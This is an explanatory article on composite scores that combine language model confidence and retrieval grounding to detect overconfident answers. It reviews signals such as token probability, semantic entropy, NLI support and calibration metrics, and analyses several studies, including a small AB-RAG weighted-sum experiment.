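# Composite scores that combine generation confidence and grounding to detect overconfident language model answers

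## What confidence, grounding and calibration measure

A composite confidence score combines two or more separate signals into one number that estimates how far a language model's answer can be trusted. In question answering, researchers often combine a measure of how sure the model is with a measure of how well outside text supports the answer. These scores are meant to detect overconfident answers, which are given with more confidence than their chance of being right warrants. The clearest example is a wrong answer given with high confidence.

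The outside text normally comes from a search. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a retriever fetches passages for a question and passes them to a language model, which writes the answer. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis et al., 2020) proposed this design partly because models that answer from their trained parameters alone cannot easily point to a source or take in new facts. RAG eases both problems, but it can also introduce errors because the retrieved passages may be irrelevant or wrong.

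*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii et al., 2025) gives an example in which a model is asked how and when to harvest chestnuts. According to one of the three passages supplied with the question, chestnuts do not all ripen together, a harvest can last up to five weeks, and most of the nuts ripen over 10 to 30 days in late August and September. The model's answer includes the claim that this 10-to-30-day window is the best time to harvest. The passage mentions the window but does not indicate that it is the best time, so it only partly supports the claim. The model's confidence when it generated the claim is a separate matter, and neither that confidence nor the passage's partial support establishes whether the claim is true.

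### Signals of confidence

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The cheapest measure of confidence reads those probabilities off the finished answer. Multiplying them gives the probability of the whole answer, but the product shrinks as answers get longer, so researchers often take the geometric mean over the $L$ tokens instead:

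$$\bar p = (p_1 \, p_2 \cdots p_L)^{1/L}$$

The geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities is called mean token probability, length-normalised probability or token confidence. Perplexity is its reciprocal. An answer of four tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has a geometric mean of 0.68 and a minimum of 0.3. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, use the minimum as a separate score. This makes sense when a single token, such as a surname or a year, determines whether the answer is correct. In their tests on Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, the minimum did very well on open-ended factual questions but ranked near the bottom on mathematical word problems.

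Token probabilities also depend on the text before the answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compared the token score of the same answer after the bare question and after the full prompt that had produced it. Across five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four datasets, the average score rose from 0.149 with the bare question to 0.732 with the full prompt. The answers' ranking by score also changed, so the prompt did more than rescale the scores. In a RAG system, the preceding text includes the retrieved passages, so the token score reflects both the model's prior knowledge and those passages.

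Other measures don't use the probabilities. They compare several answers to the same question, sampled with some randomness. Bouchard and Chauhan's simplest version is the share of samples that exactly match the original answer. A looser version uses natural language inference (NLI), the task of classifying whether one text entails another, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. An NLI model estimates the probability that the original answer and each sample contradict each other, in both directions, and the score is one minus the average of these probabilities.

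Semantic entropy refines the idea by counting meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, who introduced it, treat two answers as the same if each entails the other in the context of the question. They add up the probabilities of all answers in a cluster $c$ and compute

$$SE = -\sum_c p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94. If the second answer is "It's Paris" instead, the first two answers mean the same thing and form one cluster with probability 0.9. The entropy falls to 0.33, although the probabilities of the three strings are unchanged. Low entropy means high confidence, so Bouchard and Chauhan divide the entropy by the largest value that the number of samples allows and subtract the result from one, which gives a confidence score between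 0 and 1.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use a medical question to illustrate the kind of error that semantic entropy is suited to detect. When asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes names the correct variant of the KRAS protein and sometimes a wrong one, which yields high entropy. The clustering step can also go wrong. For a question about when a television service launched, their method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in different clusters and so overestimated the uncertainty, which was very low. Kuhn and colleagues checked the step by hand on 300 generations and found that 92.7% of the entailment judgements were correct on one dataset and 95.5% on another.

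The remaining way to measure confidence is to ask the model. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) show a model its own proposed answer and measure the probability it assigns to the answer being true, called P(True). A cruder method has the model state a percentage in words. Bouchard and Chauhan's variant allows only "correct", "incorrect" or "I am not sure", which they convert to 1, 0 and 0.5. Kadavath and colleagues also trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to predict whether they would answer a question correctly before generating an answer. The predicted probability rose when the prompt included relevant source material. Confidence therefore already responds to retrieved text, so the grounding signal in a composite score is not wholly independent of it.

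### Signals of grounding

Grounding is the relation between an answer and the retrieved text. Part of it is source support, the degree to which the text entails the answer. The NLI model can also be used here, to estimate whether a passage entails a claim. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) splits an answer into single claims, pairs each with the most relevant passage, and averages the entailment probabilities.

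Fadeeva and colleagues scored the chestnut claim with AlignScore, which gave it 0.61. AlignScore is a model trained for this sort of comparison on data from seven language tasks, including NLI. *Less is More for Improving Automatic Evaluation of Factual Consistency* (2024) describes how it works. The program splits the source into chunks of roughly 350 tokens and the answer into sentences, scores every sentence against every chunk, keeps the best score for each sentence and averages those. If the best scores of a two-sentence answer are 0.9 and 0.4, the answer gets 0.65. Averaging lets a well-supported sentence make up for an invented one, which is a good reason to score each claim separately, as Fadeeva and colleagues do. Keeping only the best chunk score can also miss support, because a claim that follows only from two facts in different chunks may not be fully supported by either chunk.

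Retrieval quality describes the retrieved passages, regardless of the answer. The retriever typically ranks passages by the similarity between a numerical representation of the question and one of each passage, which gives a rough measure of quality. Both the top similarity and the gap between the top passages and the rest can serve as signals. However, a passage on a similar topic may not contain the answer. For example, a page of chestnut recipes may closely resemble the harvesting question. *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction* (Geissler, Carella and colleagues, 2026) makes the retrieval signal more rigorous with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that uses labelled examples to set a cut-off with a chosen error rate. Its method keeps only chunks with a high chance of coming from the right source, then separately judges whether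 the answer is consistent with them.

A more direct check is whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient if and only if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in it. If the question is which country Ali lives in, a text that places Ali in Paris is not sufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

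Applying the definition requires neither a proposed answer nor the correct one, so a system can use it while it runs. A text can also be sufficient when the answer it contains is wrong. Sufficiency is therefore weaker than entailment. A text that entails a particular answer is sufficient, but a sufficient text may entail a different answer from the one the model gave. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge sufficiency in 115 hard cases, and it agreed with human labels on 93% of them, with a margin of error of about five points for a sample of that size. An entailment model that they supplied with the reference answers was right in 94% of the cases it marked sufficient, but it found only 73% of the sufficient cases.

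Some measures already combine support with retrieval quality. In one of Cherif's methods, a new search finds evidence for each claim, and the score is the highest product of entailment probability and passage relevance. A score of 0.5 can therefore mean either strong support from a passage of doubtful relevance or moderate support from a highly relevant one.

### Faithful and factual

An answer is faithful if the retrieved text entails it, and factual if it is true. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction early, for models that summarise news stories, in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. One of their models wrote of the "2016" London mayoral election, which was the correct year, although the article gave no year. The claims in this table are illustrations, judged as if the three facts about ripening given earlier were the whole of the retrieved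 text.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "Chestnuts do not all ripen at once." The passage supports this. | "Most chestnuts ripen in January", written after someone has altered the months in the passage to January. |
| Unfaithful | "Chestnuts grow inside spiny husks." Correct, but absent from the passage. | "Chestnuts grow underground." Wrong, and absent from the passage. |

Any system that accurately repeats a false claim from its source gives an answer that is faithful but false. To study such answers, Fadeeva and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite half of the retrieved passages to include plausible mistakes in dates, people, places and events.

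Papers differ on whether "hallucination" means unsupported or false content. Maynez and colleagues use it for any span that the source document does not support, even if the span is true. Bouchard and Chauhan use it for any content that is not factual. Cherif uses both senses, as separate categories. Two "hallucination" detectors may therefore detect different things, and a score that works well for one purpose can be close to useless for the other.

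In Fadeeva and colleagues' labels, 91.0% of the claims made by Llama 3B Instruct, a small open model, were true but only 37.3% were faithful, so more than half of all its claims were true but unsupported. Even a perfect detector of unfaithful claims would therefore be poor at finding false ones. It would flag 62.6% of the claims, but only 5.8% of all claims were false, so at least nine in ten flagged claims would not be false. The share of faithful claims was low partly because the prompt told the models to draw equally on the passages and on their own knowledge, but the argument does not depend on the exact figures. Lack of support was a fair sign of falsehood in Maynez and colleagues' 2020 study, where over 90% of the material their summarisers added from outside the article was wrong, but it is a much poorer sign for a model that knows a good deal.

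The scores show the same divergence. Against labels for faithfulness, AlignScore had an expected calibration error (the average gap between score and observed frequency) of 0.05 on these long answers. Against labels for truth, its error was 0.40 for Llama 3B Instruct, because that comparison penalises AlignScore for giving low values to true statements that the passages do not contain. A detector trained on one label has to be tested on that label, and it needs a separate test to support a claim that it also finds the other kind of error. The labels are also imperfect. Two people independently judged each of 100 claims, and their judgments agreed on truth 87% of the time and on faithfulness 78% of the time.

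### Where confidence and support disagree

| | Strong support | Weak support |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | Usually right, unless the source is wrong or the model has misapplied it | The main target of a composite score; also holds true answers from memory |
| Low confidence | The text backs the answer, but the model wavers | Both signals give warning |

A composite score is mainly meant to catch the confident but unsupported answers in the upper right cell, which a measure of confidence alone would miss. But lowering the score of every answer in that cell would also penalize correct ones. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 still answered correctly 35% to 62% of the time when the context was insufficient, so many confident answers without support are correct. The central design problem for composites is to lower the scores of wrong answers without lowering those of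 correct answers too far.

Answers in the upper left cell can be wrong for a different reason. A model that confidently repeats a mistaken passage scores high on both confidence and support, so no weighting of the two can reveal the error. Detecting it requires evidence about the source itself.

### Ranking and calibration

A score can be good in two quite different senses. It may put right answers above wrong ones, or its values may be honest probabilities, so that answers scored 0.8 turn out right 80% of the time. The usual measure of the first is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

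$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{right}} > s_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{right}} = s_{\text{wrong}})$$

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

The precision-recall area also depends on ranking alone, but it focuses on finding the wrong answers. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that get flagged. The area summarises precision over all levels of recall. Its chance level is the share of wrong answers in the data, so a value is hard to interpret without that share. AlignScore reached 0.075 on the truth of the Llama 3B Instruct claims, a poor result only slightly above the 0.06 or so that a random score would get.

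Calibration needs different measures. To estimate the expected calibration error (ECE), one sorts $N$ answers into bins by score and, for each bin $b$ of $n_b$ answers, compares accuracy with average confidence:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

The Brier score is the average of $(s_i - y_i)^2$ over all answers, without binning, where $s_i$ is an answer's score and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues use it because it reflects ranking and calibration together. Lower values are better for both the Brier score and the binned measure.

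In selective answering, a system gives an answer only if the answer's score passes a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective accuracy is its accuracy on those questions. With Gemini 1.0 Pro on open-ended factual questions, Bouchard and Chauhan raised accuracy from 0.28 to 0.63 by keeping only answers that scored above 0.6 on their best measure of agreement. Such a gain has to be judged together with coverage, since a system can raise its accuracy by refusing almost every question. Summary measures therefore combine results across many thresholds. Farquhar and colleagues report the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of questions refused. Fadeeva and colleagues use the prediction rejection ratio, which compares the gain from refusing the lowest-scoring answers first with the gain from refusing answers in a perfect order. A ratio of 0 is no better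 than chance, and 1 is ideal.

This toy example applies the measures to the same four answers, which score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. Only the first two are right. In each row, the last two columns show the result of setting the threshold at that row's score and giving only the answers that score at least that high.

| Score | Right? | Gap | Squared error | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
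| 0.9 | yes | 0.1 | 0.01 | 25% | 100% |
| 0.8 | yes | 0.2 | 0.04 | 50% | 100% |
| 0.7 | no | 0.7 | 0.49 | 75% | 67% |
| 0.6 | no | 0.6 | 0.36 | 100% | 50% |

The right answer scores higher in all four pairings of a right answer with a wrong one, so AUROC is 1. Yet mean confidence is 0.75 and accuracy is 0.5. The Brier score is 0.225. The ECE is 0.40 with each answer in its own bin and 0.25 with all four in a single bin. Binning can matter this much in a tiny sample, but on datasets of 734 to 1,155 questions, Kim and Kang found that changing the estimator moved their comparisons by only 0.005 to 0.027.

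Subtracting 0.25 from every score lowers mean confidence to 0.5, equal to accuracy, and leaves the ranking perfect. Matching the overall average is not enough for calibration, though. The ECE with separate bins is still 0.40, because the right answers now score 0.40 too low on average and the wrong ones 0.40 too high.

Scores can also be calibrated without separating correct answers from incorrect ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that this happens when every answer gets a confidence equal to overall accuracy, which produces an ECE of zero. In this example, all four scores would be 0.5. The AUROC would be 0.5, and the Brier score would be 0.25, slightly worse than that of the badly calibrated original scores.

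Real scores can also rank answers better than others while being worse calibrated. In one comparison in *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026), a confidence score from perplexity had an AUROC of 0.71 and an ECE of 0.74, while one from the probability of the whole sequence had an AUROC of 0.68 and an ECE of 0.52. Which score is better depends on the use. Kim and Kang caution that ECE treats a score as a probability of being right, which a token score need not be. With enough labelled answers, one can often map a score that ranks answers well onto observed frequencies, but no such mapping can make a constant score rank answers.

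For the four answers above, a threshold of 0.75 withholds both errors and keeps both correct answers despite the poor calibration. A threshold of 0.5, chosen because a score above it ought to mean the answer is more likely right than wrong, lets both errors through.

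## How single signals miss confident errors

A threshold can withhold a wrong answer only if that answer scores low. A composite score is therefore worth the extra work only if it gives low scores to some of the wrong answers that a single signal scores highly, and if it ranks answers better than its best component signal. Testing both conditions requires knowing, as a baseline, how well each signal performs alone and which errors it misses.

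### Errors that repeat

A model without the right answer often repeats the same wrong one, and measures of agreement among samples can miss these errors because they assume its guesses will vary. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all mean the same as the original wrong answer. They used this rule to sort the errors that four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters made on trivia and science questions, then tested detectors on each group. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the errors that varied and 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent ones. This drop follows almost directly from the definition, because entropy is zero when every sample has the same meaning, and a correct answer can at best tie with that. Signals that don't compare samples did a little better on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs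 of 0.46 to 0.63 for token probability and 0.53 to 0.75 for P(True).

Tan and colleagues also counted errors across nine Qwen and Llama models of 1 to 72 billion parameters. As the models grew, errors that varied across samples became much rarer, while self-consistent errors stayed about as common or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer errors overall, but checking whether samples agree misses a larger share of them.

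Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, found the same pattern in recent models. On 99 trivia questions, DeepSeek Flash made nine errors and repeated four of them in all three extra samples. Claude Sonnet 5 made eight errors and repeated two of them in all three. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.765 for DeepSeek and 0.790 for Sonnet. The confidence each model stated with its answer did far better, at 0.956 and 0.937. Averaging the two gave 0.973 and 0.926, but neither change from stated confidence alone was statistically reliable.

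The test includes only 17 errors, too few to settle which signal is best. It suggests that, for a current model, a composite may have to beat a single number that takes almost no effort to get. Wrong labels can also make correct answers look overconfident. Meyer and colleagues checked every apparent error by hand and found that seven of the answers were correct but the benchmark's automatic matching had marked them wrong.

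### What retrieved passages do to confidence

In a RAG system, the error may start in the retrieved passage. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini wrote to suggest a plausible wrong answer. They sampled 15 answers to each question in each condition and computed the share that were correct. Without a passage, the shares varied widely from question to question. They clustered near 1 with a correct passage and near 0 with a misleading one.

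A misleading passage made the models answer wrongly nearly every time, including on questions they could answer correctly without it. Zhou and colleagues counted the wrong answers but did not check whether they matched one another. Each passage promoted a particular falsehood, so the wrong answers to a question probably did agree, and a confidence score based on agreement would then be close to certainty.

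The token scores were no better at flagging errors. Zhou and colleagues estimated uncertainty from the logits, the raw scores that a model turns into token probabilities, on questions that a model answered mostly correctly without a passage but mostly incorrectly with a misleading one. With the misleading passage, uncertainty became more concentrated at low values in all three models, most sharply in Gemma3-12B. It should have risen, since the passage conflicted with what the model would otherwise have answered. The measure averages only the most confident tokens of each answer, so it could miss uncertainty in the rest. The prompt, adapted from Microsoft's guidance for RAG systems, also told the models to answer strictly from the sources. In that sense the models were following instructions, but many deployed systems give the same instruction.

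Stated confidence can fail in the same way. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) gave GPT-3.5 grade-school mathematics problems, some with false working. Without any working, its average stated confidence was 0.74 and its accuracy 0.08. With false working, confidence rose to 0.93 and accuracy fell to 0.02. GPT-4o's confidence fell slightly, from 0.92 to 0.88, although only about one answer in six was right. Both models are old and current ones seldom fail such problems, so the sizes of these gaps don't carry over to current models. But Zhou and colleagues found the same mechanism in newer models, whose confidence rises when they are given text that looks like evidence, whether or not it is true.

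Kim and colleagues also tried unreliable evidence, such as a passage in which someone guesses or vaguely remembers the right answer. On science questions, this raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 0.67 to 0.85 but left its stated confidence almost unchanged. The model used these passages, but its confidence reflected neither their help nor their unreliability. Stated confidence was higher when evidence was attributed to a reputable source rather than an anonymous post, though accuracy was not always higher too.

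The effect of irrelevant passages depends on the model. Passages taken from other questions lowered GPT-3.5's stated confidence on science questions from 0.85 to 0.71, and its accuracy fell by the same amount. *Understanding the Impact of Confidence in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ozaki, Kato et al., 2024) reports the opposite effect on confidence in Phi-3.5, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, on medical multiple-choice questions. Three irrelevant documents raised the average probability Phi-3.5 gave its wrong answers from 0.51 to between 0.80 and 0.84, depending on their position in the prompt. Its calibration error (ECE with equally filled bins) rose from 6 points to between 34 and 43. Llama 2 70B gave its wrong answers an average probability of 0.38 with or without the documents.

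Extra text of any kind seems to have made Phi-3.5 more confident in its mistakes. The probability of its wrong answers rose just as much when the prompt included a document with the correct answer as when it included other documents. This suggests that the model cannot tell whether a document is relevant, although Ozaki and colleagues count it among the models that can. Joren and colleagues found that context also makes models decline to answer less often, so a system cannot rely on the model to decline when retrieval fails.

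### A model's rating of its own answer

Asking the model to check its answer introduces a further bias. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions, each shown with one option as the answer. In one version the answer appeared in the model's own turn of the conversation, and in the other the user supplied it. The model then rated the chance that the answer was correct.

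Moving the answer into the model's own turn raised average confidence by 16 percentage points for P(True), 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with increases of 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one at a time, so the model would not have picked most of these answers itself. The result therefore reflects where an answer appears in the conversation more than any commitment to a choice. Similar gaps also appeared on mathematics problems and open-ended questions, which offer no list of options.

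The bias was uneven, so it could distort how answers rank by confidence as well as their calibration. Some wrong options received near-zero confidence when presented as the user's answers but up to 60% when presented as the model's own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting the model's answer as the user's when asking for a confidence rating. This reduced the overconfidence without retraining, and any composite that includes a self-rating could use the same framing with no extra computation.

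A model's stated confidence also depends on how the request for it is worded. Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and asked for the same probability in equivalent ways, for example as the chance of being wrong instead of right. Rewording the request moved between 4% and 9% of answers across a threshold of 0.8.

### First-token confidence as a cheap baseline

The least costly strong baseline for small models comes from one position in one answer. Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, take the first token that carries content, skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They rescale the probabilities of the 100 likeliest tokens at that position to sum to 1, and compute

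$$\phi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}, \qquad H = -\sum_{i=1}^{100} p_i \log p_i$$

The score is 1 if one token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 tokens are equally likely. The rationale is that a short factual answer often commits to a name or date with its first token, so that token's probabilities already reflect doubt about the answer. If so, repeated sampling is a slow way to measure something the model has already computed.

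Gabriel and Wang tested the score on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with 1,000 questions from each of two trivia datasets. The models answered from memory.

| Signal | Answers generated per question | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 1 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 11 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in exact wording | 11 | 0.791 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence reliably beat agreement in meaning in only three of the six pairings of model and dataset, so it is safer to treat the two as equally good, though first-token confidence takes far less computation. Their correlation averaged 0.67, and a logistic regression on both gained only 0.021 in AUROC over first-token confidence alone, so adding a second confidence signal to a composite may help little. Stated confidence came last here but did very well for the recent models that Meyer and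 colleagues tested. The best single signal evidently depends on the model, and beating stated confidence from a 7-billion-parameter model is weak evidence for a composite.

This score is not the probability that an answer is right. If a model splits its first token evenly between two names, $H$ is 0.69 and the score is still 0.85.

Gabriel and Wang also note that they did not test long answers, larger or proprietary models, or retrieval, and that the method needs token probabilities, which some commercial services withhold. They do not expect it to catch falsehoods to which the model gives high probability. The lack of retrieval tests is the most serious gap here, because a misleading passage can make a model more confident in a wrong answer, so the first token may be least informative when the source is wrong.

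### Where source support fails

Grounding signals miss different errors, including answers that faithfully copy a false passage. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B read a passage stating that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 US presidential election, and then named this invented person as president. As with the passages that Fadeeva and colleagues corrupted, the text entails the answer and is on topic, so measures of source support and retrieval quality both miss the error.

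A grounding check can also make the opposite error and reject a correct answer because the passage omits it. When Kim and colleagues gave GPT-4o passages belonging to other trivia questions, it still answered 93.5% of 200 questions correctly, against 94% with no passage. Hardly any of those passages could have supported the answers, so a system that withheld every unsupported answer would have discarded more than 14 correct ones for each error it caught. That ratio is lower for a model that knows less. GPT-3.5 got only 70% right under the same conditions. A composite score should therefore give missing support a weight that depends on how much the model knows.

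The entailment model may also give nearly every answer the same score. In HalluScan, Cherif ran six detectors on 600 answers from four models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, using 50 questions from each of three datasets. The NLI detector gave 74% of the answers a score in the top tenth of its range. That score is one minus the probability of entailment, so the detector probably marked almost everything as unsupported, perhaps because two of the datasets do not normally come with passages. Cherif's explanation is that the entailment model rates fluent text as supported whether or not it is true, but that would produce low scores. The calibration figures also fit the first reading. About 56% of the answers were wrong, and expected calibration error (ECE) cannot be smaller than the gap between the average score and the overall error rate. An average score near 0.9 is compatible with the reported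 ECE of 0.368, while an average near 0.1 would have made the ECE at least 0.46. Under either explanation, a score that varies so little adds very little information to a composite.

### Why ranking and calibration disagree in HalluScan

The six detectors rank quite differently by AUROC than by ECE. Three of them tended to rate correct answers as more suspect than wrong ones, so Cherif reversed their scores.

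| Signal | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own rating | 0.688 | 0.390 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.638 | 0.372 |
| NLI support | 0.584 | 0.368 |
| Semantic entropy (reversed) | 0.527 | 0.083 |
| Language model as judge (reversed) | 0.510 | 0.392 |
| Support multiplied by passage relevance (reversed) | 0.454 | 0.510 |

Agreement ranked the answers fairly well but was badly calibrated. Of the eighth of answers with the least agreement, 73% were wrong, compared with 36% of the eighth with the most. But most of the estimated chances of error based on agreement were between 10% and 30%, far below the true rate.

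Semantic entropy shows the opposite pattern. Its ECE of 0.083 means that its average score was within about 8 points of the overall error rate, but its AUROC was close to guessing. It resembles the constant score that is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between answers. Cherif reversed the score, reasoning that these small models tended to settle on one common misconception when wrong and to vary more when right. This behavior resembles the self-consistent errors.

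Agreement and NLI support have almost equal ECEs, 0.372 and 0.368, but agreement made the answers look too safe and NLI support made them look too risky. A plain average of the two would fall mostly between 0.5 and 0.6, close to the true error rate of 56%. Its ECE could therefore be much lower just because the two biases cancel, even if it separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

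HalluScan is weak evidence of how well the detectors work in general. The models are very small, the labels come from automatic matching, and the error rate ranged from 2.5% on one dataset to 93% on another, so a detector can raise its pooled AUROC partly by telling the datasets apart. NLI support had an AUROC of 0.62 on the dataset with the most errors and 0.41, worse than guessing, on real search queries. The detector that multiplies support by passage relevance, the only one here that combines two kinds of grounding, came last.

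### Disagreement between different models

One remedy needs no sources at all. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, compare a model's answers with those of similar models from other developers. Let $\bar s_{\text{own}}$ be the average similarity in meaning among the model's own answers, and $\bar s_{\text{cross}}$ the average similarity between its answers and the group's. Then

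$$U_{\text{own}} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{own}}, \qquad U_{\text{cross}} = \bar s_{\text{own}} - \bar s_{\text{cross}}, \qquad U_{\text{total}} = U_{\text{own}} + U_{\text{cross}} = 1 - \bar s_{\text{cross}}$$

If a model's answers have an average similarity of 0.95 to each other but only 0.40 to the group's, its own uncertainty is 0.05 and its total uncertainty is 0.60. The total nominally combines self-agreement with disagreement between models, but the self-agreement term cancels, leaving a single signal, the average difference between this model's answers and the group's.

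Hamidieh and colleagues tested a combined score, which adds disagreement between models to a measure of self-agreement, with five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, including question answering, translation and summarisation. They drew two answers from each of the five models for the combined score and ten from one model for self-agreement, so both methods used ten samples. The combined score ranked answers better than self-agreement alone. Adding disagreement between models helped most where self-agreement could not separate right answers from wrong ones. Among the 5% of answers on which a model agreed with itself most, the wrong ones showed significantly more disagreement between models than the right ones. In MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, Hamidieh says that choosing models from different companies worked better than more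 complex ways of forming the group. The method is weaker on open-ended tasks, where good answers can differ.

Comparing answers across models works only if the models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on just 9.6% of the questions where Qwen's error was self-consistent, which is encouraging for questions answered from memory. Errors are much less independent when the models read the same passage. All three models Zhou and colleagues tested followed misleading passages, so models reading the same false source would probably agree on its error.

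## A weighted sum of confidence, evidence similarity and retrieval spread

Confidence and grounding miss different errors, and the simplest way to combine them is a weighted sum. AB-RAG (Adaptive Budgeted Retrieval-Augmented Generation), which a single author described in June 2026, does this with three signals. The study is small. It ran on one laptop and cost a few dollars in paid model calls. It is useful because the author also measured each signal alone, so the sum can be compared with its parts.

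### The formula and the tests

The score is

$$\mathrm{Conf} = \mathrm{clip}(0.7\,S_1 + 0.05\,S_2 + 0.25\,S_3,\; 0,\; 1)$$

where the clip function cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

$S_1$ is generation confidence. If the model's token probabilities are available, $S_1$ is their arithmetic mean. Otherwise, the system draws three answers and sets $S_1$ to the share that agree with the most common one, so $S_1$ can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 1.

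$S_2$ is the similarity between the answer and the evidence. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and AB-RAG computes the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The cosine runs from −1 to 1, so AB-RAG adds 1 and halves the result to get a value between 0 and 1.

$S_3$ measures how much the retrieved passages differ in relevance. After the first search, a second model called a reranker reads the question together with each candidate passage and scores the passage for relevance. AB-RAG rescales these scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1, then takes their variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The author reasons that a reranker that clearly separates relevant passages from irrelevant ones will give them very different scores.

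Suppose all three samples agree, the cosine is 0.6, and two of five passages have a rescaled score of 1 while the other three have 0. Then $S_1$ is 1, $S_2$ is 0.8 and $S_3$ is 0.24, and the composite is 0.70 + 0.04 + 0.06 = 0.80.

AB-RAG also uses the score to decide when to stop searching. It starts with five passages, and if the score is below 0.6, it adds five more and answers again, for up to three rounds. Each test used 200 questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B, Llama-3.2-3B and Claude Haiku answered HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one passage, and Haiku also answered questions from TriviaQA. Only Qwen supplied token probabilities. An answer counted as right if it matched the reference answer exactly, apart from capitals, punctuation and articles.

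On TriviaQA, the extra rounds raised accuracy from 39.5% to 45.0% for Llama and from 35.5% to 40.0% for Haiku, compared with a single search for a fixed number of passages. Accuracy changed little in the other two tests. For both gains, however, the 95% confidence interval around the new accuracy includes the old one.

These are the reported AUROCs for each signal alone and for the composite:

| Test | Confidence ($S_1$) | Similarity ($S_2$) | Spread ($S_3$) | Composite |
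|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, HotpotQA | 0.607 | 0.517 | 0.429 | 0.600 |
| Llama, HotpotQA | 0.651 | 0.568 | 0.550 | 0.644 |
| Haiku, HotpotQA | 0.769 | 0.353 | 0.572 | 0.682 |
| Haiku, TriviaQA | 0.776 | 0.374 | 0.594 | 0.733 |

The composite scores lower than confidence alone in all four tests. The gap is negligible for Qwen and Llama and larger for Haiku, at 0.087 and 0.043. The author chose the weights after seeing how the single signals did on these tests, which should have favoured the composite.

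### Similarity between a short answer and a long passage

The similarity signal did worse than guessing on Haiku's answers. The author attributes this to length. The answers are often a name or a date, while a passage may run to a hundred words, so the cosine mostly reflects that mismatch rather than whether the passage supports the answer. On HotpotQA, the AUROC was 0.347 when the answer was compared with the average of the evidence, 0.398 with the closest passage and 0.313 with the top-ranked passage. Because all three were below 0.5, the author cut the signal's weight to 0.05.

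A mismatch in length would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.353. With about 65 right answers and 135 wrong ones, an uninformative signal would have an AUROC within 0.09 of 0.5 about 19 times in 20. The signal is therefore informative, but in the wrong direction, since Haiku's right answers tended to be less similar to the evidence than its wrong ones.

Exact-match marking could have caused this. It counted Haiku's "Wichita, Kansas" as wrong because the reference answer was "Wichita", and "in the year 1912" as wrong because the reference was "1912". A longer answer also shares more words with the passage, so it probably gets a higher similarity score. If so, the signal partly detects wordiness, and wordy answers are more likely to fail exact match.

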